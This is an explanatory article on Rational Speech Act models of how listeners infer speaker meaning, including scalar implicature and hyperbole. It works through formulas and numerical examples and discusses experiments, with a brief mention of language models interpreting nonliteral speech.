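# Rational Speech Act models and nonliteral language in people and artificial agents

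## What problem do Rational Speech Act models address?

Rational Speech Act (RSA) models are mathematical models of how people work out what a speaker means. In these models, the listener treats the speaker's choice of words as evidence and judges how probable each interpretation is by considering what a sensible speaker would have wanted to convey by choosing those words. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) presented the first such model. Researchers have since extended it to vague adjectives, politeness, and figures of speech such as exaggeration, metaphor and irony.

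Figures of speech show most clearly why such a model would be useful. *Nonliteral understanding of number words* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a friend who has been to a new restaurant and says, "It took a million years to get a table." The sentence is false, her listener knows it is false, and she knows that he knows. He still learns that the wait was long, though nowhere near a million years, and that she thinks it was much too long. He could not learn this by taking the sentence literally or by ignoring it because it is false.

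A sentence's literal meaning can differ from what its speaker means. The literal meaning is the set of situations in which the sentence, taken word for word, is true, while the speaker's meaning is what the speaker intends the listener to understand. The philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) held that speaker's meaning depends entirely on the speaker's intentions and does not require a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry gives the example of a driver who flashes her headlights at another car at night. The other driver realises that she wants him to believe his own lights are off, reasons that she would want this only if they were off, and concludes that they are.

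### Grice's account of conversation

RSA models descend from the theory Grice set out in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In one of his examples, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker implies more than he states, perhaps that the friend is the sort to give in to temptation. Grice coined the word implicature for what a listener infers beyond the literal meaning of the sentence.

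Listeners can draw such inferences, on Grice's account, because they take conversation to be a joint undertaking. His cooperative principle asks each participant to contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Under it he placed four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more so.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for.
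- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

The maxims matter mostly for what listeners infer when a speaker seems to break one. Suppose two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where an old friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France," which is less than he needs to know. If he assumes she is still cooperating, the most likely explanation is that she doesn't know the town and couldn't be more precise without saying something she lacked evidence for, so he infers that she doesn't know. Speakers can easily withdraw implicatures like this. A driver who is low on petrol and hears that there is a station round the corner will assume that it is open, but the speaker can add "though I don't know whether it's open" without contradicting herself.

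Figures of speech are a more drastic case. Grice distinguished quietly violating a maxim, as a liar does, from flouting it, which means breaking it so blatantly that the listener is bound to notice. Irony, metaphor and hyperbole all flout the first maxim of Quality. The listener sees that the speaker cannot believe the sentence, assumes that she is still cooperating, and looks for something related that she might want to convey. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*, which discusses the same restaurant sentence, uses the term "honest hyperbole" for open exaggeration, where the speaker isn't trying to convince anyone that the statement is true.

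Grice says little about how to find that proposition, however. For irony, he proposed that the speaker means the opposite of what they pretend to assert, so "X is a fine friend", said after a betrayal, means that X is not a fine friend. He saw that this rule fails for metaphor. The opposite of "You are the cream in my coffee" is a truism that nobody would bother to convey, so the speaker is more likely crediting the other person with some quality that cream has. For hyperbole, he gave an example ("Every nice girl loves a sailor") but no explanation. The irony rule would not help with the restaurant either, since "it did not take a million years to get a table" is also a truism. Grice's remaining advice is to look for an obviously related proposition, but many propositions are related to a long wait.

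### Why a verbal theory makes no graded predictions

Grice himself noticed this looseness. Several explanations may each preserve the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, and if the list of explanations is open-ended, the implicature is indeterminate too. He counted this in the theory's favour, since real hints are often indeterminate. But the theory provides no way to rank the explanations, for example to work out whether a forty-minute wait is more likely than a two-hour one.

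The same problem arises in more ordinary cases. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) gives the textbook derivation for "Alex ate some of the cookies". The speaker could have said "all", which would have been relevant and more informative, and she would have said it if she had known it to be true. She is well informed, so Alex did not eat them all. On this account, the implicature arises if and only if every premise holds. Yet in experiments listeners differ in how firmly they conclude "not all". The derivation is also the same whether the plate held three cookies or ten, and whether or not everyone present knows that Alex always finishes the plate.

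In their 2016 review, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank argue that an informal theory like Grice's can predict only the direction of an effect, while experimental data are matters of degree. Rival theories that agree on the direction are therefore very hard to tell apart. This limits what anyone can test with Grice's theory, though he had not set out to predict percentages. His more general remark that he wanted to see talking as "a special case or variety of purposive, indeed rational, behavior" lent itself to mathematics, because mathematical theories of rational behaviour already existed. RSA draws on two of them.

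### Signalling games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The philosopher David Lewis applied it to meaning in 1969 with what are now called signalling games. In these games, a speaker knows something that a hearer does not. She picks a message, he picks an interpretation, and in the cooperative version both win if his interpretation matches what she knows. *Game-Theoretic Approaches to Pragmatics* (Benz and Stevens, 2018) traces the work that followed from Lewis.

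Prashant Parikh used a game of this type to analyse the sentence "Every 10 minutes, a man gets mugged in New York", which ordinarily means a different man each time but could mean the same man. Suppose the odds are 95 to 5 in favour of the ordinary reading, a successful exchange earns 1 point, and using a longer, unambiguous sentence loses the speaker 0.1 points. The speaker then does best, averaging 0.995 points, by using the short sentence for the ordinary reading and a longer one for the odd reading. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Using the short sentence for the odd reading and a longer one for the ordinary reading is also an equilibrium, but it averages only 0.905 points. Parikh stipulated that people settle on the better equilibrium and left open how they reason their way to it.

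Michael Franke's iterated best response model, from 2009, describes the reasoning behind implicatures as a sequence of hearers and speakers. The first hearer takes messages literally and guesses at random among the situations in which they are true. The next speaker picks the best message for that hearer, the next hearer picks the best interpretation given that speaker, and so on until nothing changes. With "some" and "all" as the only messages, the literal hearer who gets "some" guesses between "some but not all" and "all". A speaker who means "all" therefore says "all", so the next hearer can take "some" to mean "not all". The model derives this implicature without using conversational maxims.

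This result is fragile, though. If the speaker can also say "some but not all" with little or no extra effort, they will always prefer it, and "some" becomes as ambiguous as it was at the start. Because each player picks the best option, the model also generally predicts that everyone in the same position will do the same thing. But Benz and Stevens point to experiments in which people had to pick out a coloured shape with one word, and some chose the colour while others chose the shape.

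RSA also starts with a listener who goes only by literal meaning, then alternates between speaker and listener in the same way. But its chain is short, on the view that people's capacity for such reasoning is limited. It usually ends with a listener who reasons about a speaker who reasons about the literal listener. RSA also makes graded predictions because its speaker chooses worse messages less often instead of never choosing them.

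Accounts differ on how much RSA drew on earlier game-theoretic work. Benz and Stevens write that it arose independently in cognitive science. Frank and Goodman (2012) list signalling models among the traditions they extend, and Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, credit Anton Benz and Robert van Rooij with proposing the architecture in 2007. Both accounts are probably right, in that the psychologists knew of the earlier models but approached the problem with different tools.

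### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

Those tools came from Bayesian models of cognition, which describe the mind as using the rules of probability to handle uncertainty. The central one is Bayes' rule.

You wake up and see that the street is wet. Did it rain in the night? Suppose that in your town it rains on 20 nights out of 100. This is the prior: the probability you give to rain before looking out of the window. Rain always leaves the street wet. On dry nights a cleaning lorry wets it one time in ten. So out of 100 nights, 20 are rainy and leave a wet street, and 8 of the 80 dry ones do as well. That makes 28 wet mornings, and rain accounts for 20 of them. The probability of rain, now that you have seen the street, is 20 out of 28, or about 71%. This is the posterior. Bayes' rule is the same sum in symbols, where the upright bar means "given":

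$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet}) = \frac{P(\text{wet} \mid \text{rain}) \times P(\text{rain})}{P(\text{wet})} = \frac{1 \times 0.20}{0.28} \approx 0.71$$

The first term in the numerator is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The rule multiplies how well a hypothesis explains the evidence by how plausible it was beforehand. If the lorry came every night, seeing a wet street would leave your estimate at 20%.

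Psychologists had already used such models to describe how people understand one another's actions. Someone who sees a neighbour carry an umbrella out of the house infers what the neighbour believes about the weather by asking which beliefs and aims would make the action sensible. RSA treats speaking as another such action. From the Bayesian work it took the posterior, a probability distribution over interpretations, to represent what a listener concludes. It also took the prior, which represents the listener's background knowledge and which researchers can measure. Frank and Goodman measured it by telling one group of participants that a speaker had used a word the participants did not know, and asking them to bet on which object she meant.

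In the restaurant example, the listener's conclusion depends on what he takes as evidence. If he applied Bayes' rule to the assumption that his friend's sentence is true, he would rule out every wait of a normal length. If he had given a million-year wait any probability above zero, he would now be certain of it. The RSA listener instead treats the speaker's choice of this sentence as his evidence. *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework*, a 2023 blog post, calls this the guiding idea and notes that it reaches Grice's conclusions in simple cases without positing explicit steps of argument. The post adds that some verbal derivations have no Bayesian counterpart, and that trying to build one reveals their hidden assumptions.

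Goodman and Frank replace Grice's maxims with a single principle, that speakers choose words according to how useful they are to the listener. Scontras and colleagues show that the basic version of this principle still contains counterparts of Quality, Quantity and Manner. The counterpart of Quality is a problem for nonliteral language, because a speaker who sticks to true sentences would never have mentioned a million years. Kao and colleagues therefore had to extend the basic model to account for her remark.

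### What kind of explanation this is

RSA does not require people to do all this arithmetic during a conversation. Goodman and Frank describe it as a computational-level theory, a term from the vision scientist David Marr. A theory at this level specifies the problem the mind solves and the right solution. Marr's algorithmic level covers the steps the mind takes to reach that solution, and a third level covers the workings of the brain. For example, the rules of arithmetic determine the sum of 17 and 25, but not whether someone finds it by carrying the one, counting on her fingers or remembering the answer.

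Grice's theory needs a similar reading, since people rarely go through his chain of reasoning when they understand a hint. Degen describes the drawbacks of this restriction. Exact Bayesian inference becomes intractable when there are many possible meanings and utterances, so the mind must be taking shortcuts that the theory does not describe. Real listeners also have limited memory and attention. A close match between an RSA model and people's answers is therefore evidence about the problem they are solving, but rather weak evidence about how they solve it.

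Machines that take instructions in ordinary language also have to work out what speakers mean, so a theory of this problem applies to them too. Grice noted that his maxims assume that the purpose of talk is to exchange information, and that his scheme needed widening to cover directing what other people do. His own examples are close to instructions: if I am mending a car and need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. "Could you close the door?" is literally a question about ability, but a helper who answered "yes" without closing it would have missed the request. Someone who tells a booking assistant to avoid a restaurant because it takes a million years to get a table wants short waits. A system that stored the figure, or rejected the complaint as false, would make bad bookings. Many such assistants run on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict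 text. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) examines how these models interpret numbers that speakers do not mean literally.

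## How does the basic model work out what a speaker means?

The basic RSA model has three nested agents. The literal listener, L0, takes every sentence as true and reasons no further. The pragmatic speaker, S1, chooses her words by considering how L0 would interpret them. The pragmatic listener, L1, infers from those words what S1 probably wanted to convey. L1 represents an ordinary listener, and the other two exist only in his reasoning. The word "rational" therefore describes what listeners assume about speakers, not necessarily how speakers behave, and Goodman and Frank allow that the assumption may be optimistic.

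### The three formulas

To build a model, a researcher first lists the states *s*, the possible ways the world might be, and the utterances *u*, the things the speaker could say. The formula for the literal listener is:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto [[u]](s) \times P(s)$$

Here P(s) is the prior for the state, and u(s) is 1 if the utterance, taken literally, is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each state by its sum over all states gives probabilities that add up to 1. L0 therefore gives zero probability to states in which the utterance is false and divides the probability among the rest.

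The pragmatic speaker knows the true state and has to pick an utterance:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha \, [\ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

The part in square brackets is the utility of the utterance, or how much it is worth to her. It goes up with the probability that L0 would give to the true state after hearing the utterance, and down with the cost C(u). Cost covers anything that makes an utterance harder to produce whatever its meaning, such as its length, its complexity or the difficulty of calling the word to mind. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm and exp is its inverse, so the formula simplifies to:

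$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto P_{L_0}(s \mid u)^{\alpha} \times e^{-\alpha C(u)}$$

The rationality parameter, alpha (α), sets how strongly the speaker prefers the better utterance. If alpha is 1 and all utterances cost the same, she chooses each one in proportion to the probability L0 would give the true state after hearing it. She picks the best utterance almost every time when alpha is large, and almost at random among the true ones when it is close to 0.

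The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \times P(s)$$

The pragmatic listener estimates how likely the speaker, S1, would have been to choose the utterance in each possible state, and weights that likelihood by the state's prior probability.

### "Some" and "all" by hand

Suppose Alex ate either some but not all of the cookies or all of them, and the two are equally likely. The speaker can say "some" or "all", at equal cost, and alpha is 1. "Some" is literally true in both states, since someone who ate all the cookies also ate some.

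L0 hears "some" and splits his belief evenly, 0.5 for each state. If he hears "all", he is certain that Alex ate them all.

If Alex ate only some, S1 says "some" because it is her only true sentence. If Alex ate all of them, "all" would lead L0 to the truth with probability 1 and "some" with probability 0.5. She therefore says "all" two times in three and "some" one time in three.

When L1 hears "some", it considers how likely the speaker was to say it in each state. The speaker would certainly have said it in the first state and would have said it one time in three in the second, so L1 assigns a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 0.75, to Alex having left some cookies. L0 assigns only 0.5 given the same sentence and prior, and the difference between the two probabilities is the implicature.

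With alpha at 4, the speaker who knows that Alex ate everything gives "all" a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of 0.5⁴, or 1/16. She says "some" only one time in seventeen, so when L1 hears it, the probability that Alex ate some but not all rises to 17/18, or 0.944. In this example, the probability for any alpha is (1 + 2^α) ÷ (2 + 2^α). As alpha approaches 0, the speaker comes to care only about telling the truth, but L1 can still learn something from her. The probability approaches two thirds, because "some" is the only true sentence in one state and one of two in the other.

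Cost matters once the speaker has more messages to choose from. The implicature disappears if she can say "some but not all" at no extra cost, as it does in Franke's iterated best response model. With alpha at 1, S1 then says "some" one time in three in either state, and L1 is back at 0.5. But if "some but not all" costs 2 units more than the other two messages, a speaker who wants to convey that meaning says plain "some" about 79% of the time, and L1, on hearing "some", gives that meaning a probability of 0.70. Degen regards this as an advantage of RSA over theories in which the longer alternative leads to a contradiction, but the solution depends on the modeller setting a sensible cost. Some independent evidence suggests that listeners take cost into account. Goodman and Frank describe reference games in which messages cost different amounts of money, and others in which some messages were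 slower to type on an on-screen keyboard. In both, the cost of the messages a speaker had passed over affected how people interpreted the one she sent.

L1's interpretation also depends on the prior. Suppose everyone knows that Alex nearly always finishes the plate, so the prior for "all" is 0.9. If L0 still treats the two states as equally likely, S1 behaves as before, and L1's probability for "some but not all" rises from 0.10 to 0.25 after hearing "some". L1 therefore still infers that Alex probably finished the cookies. Modellers disagree about whether L0 should also use this prior. If it does, L1's probability rises only to 0.19.

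People seem to give the prior less weight than the basic model does. In one experiment that Scontras and colleagues describe, a character throws 15 marbles into a pool and an observer reports that some of them sank. Marbles nearly always sink, so the basic model predicts that listeners will still believe all of them did. Participants concluded that some had not. The researchers accounted for this by adding to L1's reasoning the possibility that the situation is odd and the usual expectations do not apply. The addition is sensible, but they made it after the basic model had underestimated how strongly people would draw this conclusion.

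### What the speaker maximises

The logarithm in the speaker's formula comes from information theory, which measures how surprising an event is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. Surprisal is 0 for an event that is certain to happen and about 0.69 for an event with probability 0.5, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

S1 maximises informativity by choosing the words that minimise the surprisal of the true state for L0 once he has heard them. If Alex ate everything and S1 says "all", L0's surprisal is zero. If she says "some", it is 0.69. If she says something false, L0 gives the true state no probability and his surprisal is infinite, so the basic speaker never says anything false.

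Measured this way, the information a word gives depends on the situation, which the textbook derivation of "not all" ignores. Suppose the plate held three cookies, and Alex is equally likely to have eaten one, two or three. After "some", the surprisal of Alex having eaten all three is 1.1. With ten cookies on the plate, the surprisal of Alex having eaten all ten is 2.3. When Alex ate everything, S1 would therefore use "some" less often for the larger plate, one time in eleven for ten cookies against one time in four for three. After "some", L1 assigns a probability of one in a hundred to Alex having eaten all ten cookies, and one in nine to Alex having eaten all three. In 2023, Degen knew of no detailed test of this prediction.

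### Blue squares and blue circles

Frank and Goodman designed their original model for a simpler task, a reference game. In a reference game the speaker wants to pick out one of several objects that both people can see, and the listener has to guess which. Take a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may say one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". If every object is equally likely and alpha is 1, S1 chooses her words with these probabilities:

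| Object she means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Green square | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

"Circle" applies to one object and "blue" to two, so the speaker is twice as likely to call the blue circle "circle" as "blue". No word applies only to the blue square, so she is equally likely to call it "blue" or "square". She therefore says "blue" with probability 0.50 for the blue square and 0.33 for the blue circle. When L1 hears "blue", it compares these probabilities and gives the blue square 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. As with the cookies, if she had meant the circle, she would probably have said "circle".

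A strong enough prior can reverse this. If L1 thinks the circle is more than 1.5 times as likely to be the topic as the blue square, perhaps because its shape stands out, L1 will interpret "blue" as the circle.

In this game, when L0 divides his belief evenly, S1 chooses each true word in inverse proportion to the number of objects it fits. Frank and Goodman tested this rule and the listener's inference separately. They recruited 745 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and used one trial from each. Every trial showed three objects that varied in two of three features: colour, shape and texture. Each of the target's two varying features appeared on one, two or all three objects, which produced seven kinds of display.

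The 206 people in the speaker group saw one object marked and bet on which of two words a speaker would use for it. The 263 in the listener group read a word and bet on which object the speaker meant. Another 276 people bet on the object without knowing the word, and their bets supplied the prior. Everyone divided a total of 100 between the options, so each answer was a probability.

The model's predictions correlated with the speaker group's average bets at 0.98 and with the listener group's at 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match. The prior alone correlated with the listeners' bets at only 0.19, so it could not have produced the 0.99 without the speaker model. Frank and Goodman fixed alpha at 1 and gave all words the same cost, so they had nothing to adjust to make the model fit the listener data.

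However, the 0.99 correlation is inflated by predictions of 0 or 100, as when a word fits only one object, because getting those right requires only knowing what the word means. Without them, the listener correlation was 0.87, which is still high for a model with no free parameters and is a better measure of how well the pragmatic part works. The data are also averages over many people who each gave one answer, so they cannot show whether any one person reasons like L1.

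### A speaker who has seen only part of the situation

The three formulas assume that the speaker knows the true state. Often she doesn't, and the listener knows it. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, extended the model to this case and used it to test a prediction. If listeners infer "not all" from "some" because the speaker would have said "all" if it were true, the inference should weaken when she didn't know enough to say "all".

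S1 in their model weighs each utterance by its average utility over the states she considers possible. A general version of the formula covers speakers who are certain of the state and speakers who are not. The speaker tries to bring the listener's beliefs as close as she can to her own, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When she is certain of the state, the divergence reduces to the listener's surprisal for that state.

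Suppose Laura has received three letters and opened two, both of which held cheques. She doesn't know whether the third does. "All of the letters have cheques" might be false, in which case its surprisal would be infinite, so its average utility is negative infinity. She therefore says "some" whether two or three of the letters have cheques. A listener who knows that she opened only two learns nothing from "some" about whether the third has one.

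Goodman and Stuhlmüller put 50 people in the position of this listener. Each read three short stories about a speaker who had three objects of a kind that nearly always had a certain property. The speaker said she had looked at one, two or all three objects, and that some had the property. Participants then bet on how many of the three had it. When the speaker had looked at all three, they bet much less on three than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, this difference disappeared, and they bet significantly more on three than when she had looked at them all.

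In a second experiment, 50 more people read the same stories with a number in place of "some". The model treats "one" as literally meaning "at least one", so "exactly one" is itself an implicature. Suppose Laura has opened two of the three letters and says that one has a cheque inside. The model predicts that listeners will rule out a total of three, because she would have said "two" if both had held cheques. They should still consider both one and two possible, because the unopened letter might hold a cheque. Participants' bets followed this pattern, with significantly more on one than on three and no significant difference between one and two.

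This is better evidence for RSA than a high correlation alone. Some linguists hold that the grammar of the sentence produces the "not all" reading of "some", and on a strict version of that view the speaker's knowledge should make no difference. Goodman and Stuhlmüller accept that a rule could be added to such a theory for speakers who lack full knowledge, but the result with numbers would require a more elaborate rule. RSA explains both results by assuming that the speaker wants to be informative.

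The model's quantitative fit, a correlation of 0.96, needs more caution because the researchers chose alpha (3.4) and the base rate of the property (0.62) to match data from the same two experiments. They also excluded trials in which participants didn't believe the story about what the speaker knew. In the first experiment, this removed about two in five of the trials with a partly informed speaker. A fuller model that included the excluded trials did about as well, at 0.95, while the typical correlation for a single participant was 0.75. Scontras and colleagues add that the published predictions came from a simpler speaker than the one in the published formula. This simpler speaker picks one state from those she thinks possible and speaks as though it were true, so she sometimes risks saying something false.

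Alpha was 1 in one study and 3.4 in the other. In the two-state cookie example, the listener would give "some but not all" a probability of 0.75 with the first value and 0.92 with the second. Alpha is therefore better understood as a setting for a particular task than as a fixed property of people.

### Why the reasoning stops

Just as L1 reasons about S1, a further speaker, S2, can reason about L1, and a listener, L2, can reason about S2. *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework* describes the resulting regress, in which my interpretation depends on what you expected it to be, which depends on what you think I think you meant, and so on without end. The literal listener ends this regress and brings the ordinary meanings of words into the calculation. The modeller can instead start from a literal speaker, who picks any true sentence at random. But the first listener to reason about her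 learns nothing extra from "blue", because she would say it half the time when she means the blue square and half the time when she means the blue circle, so he needs a more sophisticated speaker to infer more.

Further steps sharpen the inference, and by how much depends on the example and on alpha:

| Listener | "some" → not all (alpha 1) | "blue" → blue square (alpha 1) | "blue" → blue square (alpha 4) |
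|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| L2 | 0.83 | 0.64 | over 0.99 |
| L3 | 0.88 | 0.65 | over 0.99 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

The largest change usually comes at L1. In the "some" column, L1 with alpha at 2 would give exactly the same 0.83 as L2. From that judgment alone, a researcher couldn't tell whether a listener thinks one step further or expects a more careful speaker.

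Yuan, Monroe and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Rational Speech Act model*, ran up to 50 rounds on randomly generated vocabularies, with alpha fixed at 1, and measured how often the listener recovered the speaker's meaning. Accuracy rose with every round, because each one moves the speaker and listener closer to having a separate word for each meaning, but most of the gain came in the first few.

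However, more steps of reasoning can make communication worse. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that each step improves a weighted sum of how well the words inform the listener and how random the speaker's choice of words remains. Alpha is the weight on informing the listener. They analysed a simple case with equally likely meanings, no costs and words that fit objects to a degree instead of being simply true or false. In that case, alpha above 1 drives the speaker and listener towards a perfect code, while alpha below 1 drives them towards words that convey nothing.

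People don't appear to reason through many levels of this recursion. *The Flatland Fallacy* reports a similar limit in economic games, where players rarely reason more than two steps ahead of one another. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared different depths of RSA with answers from an online reference game. A single step with alpha at 0.9 matched best, and agreement got worse as they added steps.

Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, looked at individual participants. A listener could solve the simple displays by imagining a speaker who picks true words at random. To solve the complex ones, like the blue square, he had to assume that she prefers informative words. Participants chose the right object in 77% of the simple trials and 57% of the complex ones. The second figure is close to the 0.6 that L1 gives for "blue", but it averages people who behaved quite differently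 from one another. Most were either guessing between the two candidates or choosing the right one at least three times in four. A model with a mixture of literal and more sophisticated listeners predicted the data better than one in which everybody was L1.

Evidence for deeper reasoning is limited. Goodman and Frank put the share of people who showed it in one of the more complex tasks at about 15%. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* concludes that people who are new to reference games do not robustly tend to use even the reasoning that the complex displays require. For this task, then, L1 is better understood as a level of reasoning that some listeners reach than as a description of the typical listener.

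## How can a false statement tell the listener something true?

Further steps of reasoning would not help the listener whose friend says she waited a million years for a table. If L0 rules out a state, every later speaker and listener rules it out too. The basic model can therefore narrow a literal meaning but never leave it. The proof takes three lines. Suppose that the utterance *u* is false in state *s* and that alpha is greater than zero:

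$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto 0 \times P(s) = 0$$

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto 0^{\alpha} \times e^{-\alpha C(u)} = 0$$

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto 0 \times P(s) = 0$$

If a sentence is false in a state, L0 gives that state zero probability on hearing it. S1 therefore never chooses the sentence to convey that state, however little effort it takes to say. L1 multiplies the prior by S1's zero, so it also gives the state zero probability, and the same happens at L2. The proof assumes only that the speaker has at least one true sentence for every state, since otherwise S1's formula divides zero by zero. *(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) sets out this proof before proposing a listener that considers which figure of speech the speaker is using.

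The model can handle the "not all" reading of "some", because that reading picks out one of the states in which "some" is true. But as Scontras and colleagues put it, the model has no way for "blue" to mean "green". Making the literal meaning improbable doesn't help, because L1 has already ruled out every other state.

### A second dimension and an unknown goal

Kao and colleagues kept the literal meanings of numbers, so "10,000 dollars" still means exactly 10,000 dollars in their model. They changed what the speaker may want to convey and how much the listener knows about it.

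In their model, a meaning consists of the state *s*, here the price, and the speaker's affect *a*, which is 1 if she thinks the price is too high and 0 if she doesn't. The speaker also has a communicative goal *g*, which determines whether she wants to convey the price, her affect, or both. The listener doesn't know this goal.

L0 knows nothing about goals. He believes the price he hears and guesses the feeling from what he knows about how people react to such prices:

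$$P_{L_0}(s, a \mid u) = \begin{cases} P_A(a \mid s) & \text{if } s = u \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

P_A(a | s) is the affect prior, the probability that a buyer who paid *s* has the feeling *a*. Number words don't literally describe feelings, so only this background knowledge connects the two.

The speaker's formula is:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s, a, g) \propto e^{-C(u)} \times P_{L_0}\big(g(s,a) \mid u\big)$$

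The goal *g* is a projection, a function that takes the whole meaning and returns the part that matters. If the kettle cost 500 dollars and the buyer thinks that was too much, the price goal returns "500" and the affect goal returns "too expensive". The last term in the formula is the total probability that L0, on hearing the utterance, gives to meanings that match the true one in the relevant part. The speaker doesn't care whether L0 is wrong about anything else. The formula omits alpha, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

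Scontras and colleagues explain the same idea by sorting states into groups. Suppose a coffee cost 3, 7 or a million dollars, and the buyer feels either good or bad about it, which makes six states. These form three groups if the speaker wants to convey the price, two if the speaker wants to convey the feeling, and six if the speaker wants to convey both. The speaker succeeds if L0 infers the right group.

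The pragmatic listener considers every goal she might have had:

$$P_{L_1}(s, a \mid u) \propto \sum_{g} P_S(s) \, P_A(a \mid s) \, P_G(g) \, P_{S_1}(u \mid s, a, g)$$

P_S is the prior for prices and P_G the prior for goals. Kao and colleagues made all goals equally likely.

The speaker still obeys something like Grice's maxim of Quality, but only for the part of the meaning she wants to convey. She may choose a sentence that makes L0 certain of something false, but never about that part.

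### A kettle for 10,000 dollars

A buyer has paid 50, 500 or 10,000 dollars for a kettle, with prior probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. The chance that she finds the price too high is 0.1 at 50 dollars, 0.6 at 500 and 1 at 10,000. Before she says anything, the probability that she found the kettle too expensive is 0.80 × 0.1 + 0.19 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.20. She can name any of the three prices without effort, and alpha is 1. She is equally likely to want to convey the price or her feeling about it.

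If she wants to convey the price, she has to name it, because any other number would give L0 the wrong one. If she wants to convey her feeling, she considers what L0 would guess about it from each number. These are the probabilities with which she chooses each one:

| What she wants to convey | "50" | "500" | "10,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it was too expensive | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| That it was not too expensive | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 |

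A buyer who wants to convey that she feels she paid too much says "10,000" 59% of the time, whatever she paid. The literal listener, L0, will probably infer the wrong price but the right feeling, and the feeling is all she wants to convey. A buyer who didn't mind the price never says "10,000" to convey her feeling, because L0 would be certain that she did mind.

L1 hears "10,000" and works backwards. The buyer must have found the kettle too expensive, and there are three ways this could have happened:

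| Price, if she found it too expensive | Prior | Chance she says "10,000" | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.080 | 0.29 | 0.024 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.114 | 0.29 | 0.034 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.79 | 0.008 | 0.12 |

The chance in the upper two rows is half of 0.59 because a buyer who paid 50 or 500 would say "10,000" only if her goal were to convey her feeling. A buyer who really paid 10,000 would also say it if her goal were to convey the price.

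The listener is now certain that she found the kettle too expensive, although the prior chance was only 0.20. His probability for a price of 500 dollars has gone up from 0.19 to 0.52, and he thinks it 92% likely that she was conveying her feeling. The probability of 500 dollars rose only because he inferred from the number she named that she was unhappy with the price, and people who pay 500 dollars for a kettle are unhappy much more often than people who pay 50. If he had known for certain that she was conveying her feeling, he would have given the three prices probabilities of 0.39, 0.56 and 0.05, which are their shares among buyers who think they paid too much.

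The literal price doesn't have to be possible. If the listener were sure that no kettle costs 10,000 dollars, he would assign a probability of 0.41 to 50 dollars and 0.59 to 500. The model only requires the literal listener, L0, to know how somebody would feel about such a price. Similarly, nobody waits a million years for a table, but we can easily say how anyone who did would feel.

If 10,000 dollars were an ordinary price, however, the listener would probably take the speaker literally. With priors of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 and everything else the same, he gives the literal price a probability of 0.83. He interprets the same sentence as a report or an exaggeration depending on what he knows about prices, without the model labeling it as hyperbole in advance.

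Alpha hardly affects the reading of "10,000". However high it goes, the three probabilities stay within about 0.03 of 0.36, 0.52 and 0.12. It matters much more for "500". With alpha at 1, the listener who hears "500" gives a price of 50 dollars a probability of 0.49, which seems far too high. This is mainly because buyers who want to convey that they didn't mind the price say "500" almost a third of the time, although "50" would convey it better. With alpha at 4, they rarely do this, and the listener gives 500 dollars a probability of 0.85.

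Once the listener has decided that the buyer is conveying her annoyance, he learns nothing more about the price from the size of her exaggeration, because an annoyed buyer with this goal chooses her words in the same way whatever she paid. "A million dollars" would lead him to the same estimate as "10,000". This is a limitation of the model, in which Kao and colleagues gave affect only two values for simplicity. If the model included degrees of annoyance, a larger exaggeration could convey a stronger feeling and so suggest a higher price.

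### Why neither change works alone

If the model includes affect but the speaker always wants to convey both price and feeling, she has to name the true price, because any other number gives L0 the wrong one. As in the basic model, the probability that she names a false price is zero, so the listener concludes that the kettle cost 10,000 dollars and that the buyer was upset about it. The affect prior only determines how likely someone who really paid that much is to be upset.

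Now suppose the speaker's goals can vary but meanings consist of prices alone. She may want to convey the price exactly or roughly, but she has no reason to name a price far from the true one. The listener might take "10,000" to mean 10,001, but he will not take it to mean 500.

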